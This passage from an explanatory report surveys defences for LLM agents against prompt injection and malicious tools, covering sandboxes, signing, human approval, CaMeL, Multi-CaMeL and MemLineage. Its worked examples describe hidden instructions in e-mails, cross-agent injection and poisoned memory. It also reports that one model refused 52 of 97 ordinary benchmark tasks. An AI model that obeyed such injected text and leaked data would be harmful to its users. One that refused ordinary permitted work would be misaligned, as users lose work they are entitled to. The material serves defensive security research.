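### Permissions and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses a rule of thumb from the developer Simon Willison that an agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. The office assistant's mail-reading agent does all three. Taking away its ability to send mail would break this combination only if it could not get another agent to send the mail, as it got the coding agent to run the converter program.

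Permissions can depend on the task as well as the agent. Progent, a defence from 2025, limits an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it against an attacker that rewrites its injection six times, using only feedback on which attempts succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent cut the attack's success rate from 52.4% to 7.7%.

SkillDetonate used a sandbox to test skills, but a sandbox can also confine an agent during everyday work by restricting its access to files and the network. Sandboxing is the main protection against malicious code. The code in Zhao and colleagues' malicious MCP servers worked every time because nothing confined it. If the coding agent's sandbox contains no passwords and can connect only to a package registry, a password-stealing package has little to steal and no obvious place to send it. *CARI* describes a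 related design, IsolateGPT, that gives each untrusted extension its own isolated environment.

Isolation fails when the agent connects the isolated parts. Errico and colleagues point out that an agent with several MCP servers can carry data from one network to another. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an agent that analyses a company database. A sandbox stops the agent's code from damaging other systems, but private data can still leak through the agent's charts and answers.

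### Signing and pinning

Pinning means specifying the exact version of a component, ideally with its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A company that had pinned an earlier version of Microsoft's agent-framework would not have installed the two malicious versions. But pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp added the malicious code, so a signature from that publisher would have been valid. An attacker who takes over a genuine publisher's release process may also be able to sign malicious versions. Similarly, Errico and colleagues found that the official MCP registry requires publishers to prove only that they own a code repository or web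 domain, and does not require a review of the code.

Neither measure prevents the code on a remote MCP server from changing, and OX Security found that most of the malicious-looking servers it flagged were remote. A company using a remote server can save a hash of the tool descriptions it approved and block the server if they change. But this check won't detect a publisher who keeps the description of a mail-sending tool and changes the code behind it to copy every message. The company's remaining protection is to limit the data it sends to the server.

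### Human approval

An approval request works best when the employee expects the action and can see its important details. A request that reads "Send the draft contract to Anna?" gives no protection against a false address. A better request shows the full address and warns that the address came from an outside e-mail and differs from the one in the company directory.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider user approval fairly easy for an e-mail assistant used at a desk, but harder through a voice interface. Even a careful reader could miss confidential text encoded in invisible characters. They also warn against exempting messages to the user's coworkers from approval, because an attacker may want the assistant to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

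Tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An employee who sees 50 genuine requests a day and a malicious one every few months has little reason to read each one closely. Requiring approval only for payments, new recipients and deletions would reduce the number of requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not measure how often people approve malicious actions, so we cannot use their analysis to estimate the "not blocked" factor.

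### Six designs that restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data |
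| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Make the second model return false information |
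| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the system reads outside data | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before writing the final answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to put the delivery date from Supplier A's latest e-mail into a draft contract and send the draft to Anna. The e-mail contains a hidden instruction to send the company's price records to an outsider. CaMeL would handle the task as follows:

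1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the e-mail. It writes a program that fetches the e-mail, extracts the date, inserts it in the draft, looks up Anna in the company directory and sends the draft.
2. The program fetches the e-mail and stores it in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model reads the e-mail and returns a date. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything even if it follows the hidden instruction.
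4. The interpreter, which is the ordinary software that runs the program, records that the date came from the e-mail.
5. Before the program sends the draft, the interpreter checks the company's policy, for example whether Anna may receive contracts.

The price records stay where they are because the program has no step that sends them. Under control-flow integrity, outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The second model could still return the wrong date.

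### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. They asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider.

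The planning models of the database agent and the orchestrator never received that instruction, so their programs did not change. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planning model then added a step that e-mailed the data to the outsider.

Multi-CaMeL, designed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, lets agents communicate through two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with a record of where it came from, and the receiving agent's planning model cannot read that data.

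To test this, they divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents and an orchestrator. The resulting benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, has 97 ordinary tasks. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
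| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, all of which crossed from one agent to another as in the Slack example. The benchmark's fixed attacks were not designed to exploit that weakness, so the 0.2% success rate may greatly understate what a determined attacker could achieve against separately protected agents.

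Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also depends on how well the interpreter tracks data. The current interpreter can miss indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides which branch of a program sets a variable. The design covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, and it does not yet cover shared memory. The office assistant has such a hierarchy, but a false entry could still pass between its agents through their shared memory.

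### Tracking a memory's origin until the agent acts

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses the memory problem by recording each entry's source and the older entries that influenced it. The agent can use an entry from an outside source to answer questions. But a separate check blocks any sensitive action the agent proposes, such as sending mail, if the reason for the action traces back to outside content. Ouyang and Hou contrast this with FIDES, which also labels an agent's data but does not keep the labels when the agent saves a summary.

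MemLineage's main test used scripted attacks and no language model. Checking signatures alone stopped only one of the three attacks, because an agent's summary has a valid signature even if it repeats a stranger's claim. MemLineage stopped all three and allowed all four harmless tasks. This shows that its rules work as designed when the origin records are correct.

The tests with real models were small. In one test, an agent summarised an outside document and retrieved the summary in its next session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could plausibly be as high as 16%.

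Ouyang and Hou also tested the check on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, placing it in front of an agent's tools. They ran the tasks once with a normal agent and once with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results.

| Response to a blocked action | Normal agent: attacks | Normal agent: tasks completed | Trusting agent: attacks | Trusting agent: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
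| No defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Refuse | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Remove the untrusted content and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Replace untrusted values with trusted ones | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The last row is optimistic because the trusted values came from the benchmark's own correct answers. A company would need a reliable source for them, such as its accounting system. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these tasks test the check on actions but not the tracking of memories.

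MemLineage can lose an entry's origin. In one version, a model scores how strongly an old entry influenced a new one, and the outside label passes on only if the score is above a threshold. Ouyang and Hou simulated a score that falls with each summary:

score at step k = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The score falls from 0.9 for the first summary to 0.44 for the third and 0.22 for the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary counts as trusted, and the agent could send a contract to a false address for Anna that has survived all five summaries. The label also disappears if the agent fails to record the older entry.

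A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded origin. But it also blocked a harmless e-mail that the user had directly asked the agent to remember to send. The agent would have to ask that user again.

### False data in a permitted action

A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker who wants the assistant to carry out the user's request with a false value. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that imitate the format of genuine data so that a model extracts the wrong value from a tool's result.

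| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| CaMeL's separation of planning and reading, without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with explicit policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with policies that also track indirect influence | 0% |

The separation alone stopped only about half of these attacks. Stopping all of them requires a precise policy for every value that matters, which is much harder to achieve in a company than on a benchmark.

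For example, a policy could require every recipient's address to come from the company directory or the employee's request. This would stop the assistant from sending Anna's contract to an address it learned from a stranger's e-mail. It would also block e-mails to a supplier's genuine new address until someone updated the directory, and it would not stop an e-mail to the right person containing the attacker's bank account details.

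### Recovery after a compromise

If the company discovers a false address in the shared memory, it first has to stop the agents from using it. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack would remove the address, but also every genuine memory saved since. If the company has a record of which entries were derived from which, it could instead delete the false address and whatever the agents derived from it. It would also have to check the skills, plans and files the agents had written since the attack.

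If a malicious package has stolen passwords and access keys, the company has to cancel and replace them, because they still work after the package is uninstalled. Least privilege makes this quicker because the package could reach fewer keys. Neither rollback nor new keys can undo the disclosure of a contract that the assistant has already sent to a stranger.

The research offers little help with this stage, as Truong-Le and colleagues' count of defences showed. Chen, Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and also found little on withdrawing an agent's permissions or keeping its memory intact. Only two focused mainly on running such systems day to day.

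### Firm guarantees or flexible agents?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They would rather build more limited agents that an attacker cannot redirect.

Errico and colleagues, who work for companies that sell security and compliance products or MCP services, put more value on flexibility. A useful agent looks for information it lacks and tries something else when it hits an error, so nobody can list all its actions in advance. They propose protecting the agent in layers, with limited permissions, sandboxes, monitoring and a central gateway for MCP servers.

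Fixed plans substantially reduce utility. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 multi-agent tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the combined loss was about 14 points.

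Most of the failures happened because the planning model wrote the program before seeing any data. Sometimes the task turned out to need another step. In other cases, an agent could not find the requested data and returned something similar, and the program continued with it. For example, if the office assistant requested March's sales figures and received February's, it could put them in the report without detecting the error.

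The loss on MultiAgentDojo was also smaller for the strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks there, possibly because they resembled a security test, which makes its results hard to interpret. The refusal count is also hard to reconcile with the 69.1% of tasks Fable 5 completed without CaMeL, so the count may come from a different setup.

Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off with single agents. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested but caused the largest loss of utility on four of five models. The table shows results on GPT-4o-mini for three of the other defences. Some of the researchers also helped develop DRIFT and PIGuard.

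| Defence | Attack success after rewriting | Loss of ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | n/a |
| PIGuard (filter) | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| Progent (permissions based on the request) | 7.7% | At most 7 points |
| DRIFT (plan and rules based on the request) | 6.4% | 18 points |

The conflict is sharpest when a user lets outside text decide what the agent does, such as by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of such tasks, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for more precise requests. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success rates on these tasks to 11% or less, but often by allowing the agent only to read, which would also prevent it from doing most of what was on the list.

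GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so CaMeL's fixed plan had no measurable benefit there. Supporters of flexible agents can cite this result, but Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the attacks were static and that participants in a large public competition broke every leading model tested.

How much utility a company should give up depends on what an attack would cost. Suppose a fixed plan makes 14 more tasks in every 100 fail, and each failure costs $10 of an employee's time. The plan then costs an average of $1.40 per task. If a successful attack would cost $50,000, the plan pays for itself if it prevents at least one attack in about every 36,000 tasks. If an attack would cost at most $100, the plan would have to prevent at least one in about every 71 tasks.

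Based on these invented figures, fixed plans are better for payments, contracts and deletions, and flexible agents for research that needs no private data and no ability to send anything. The office assistant could use both, but it would have to pass the research agent's findings to the other agents as untrusted data. If the orchestrator copied the findings into its instructions, it would recreate the weakness in the Slack example.
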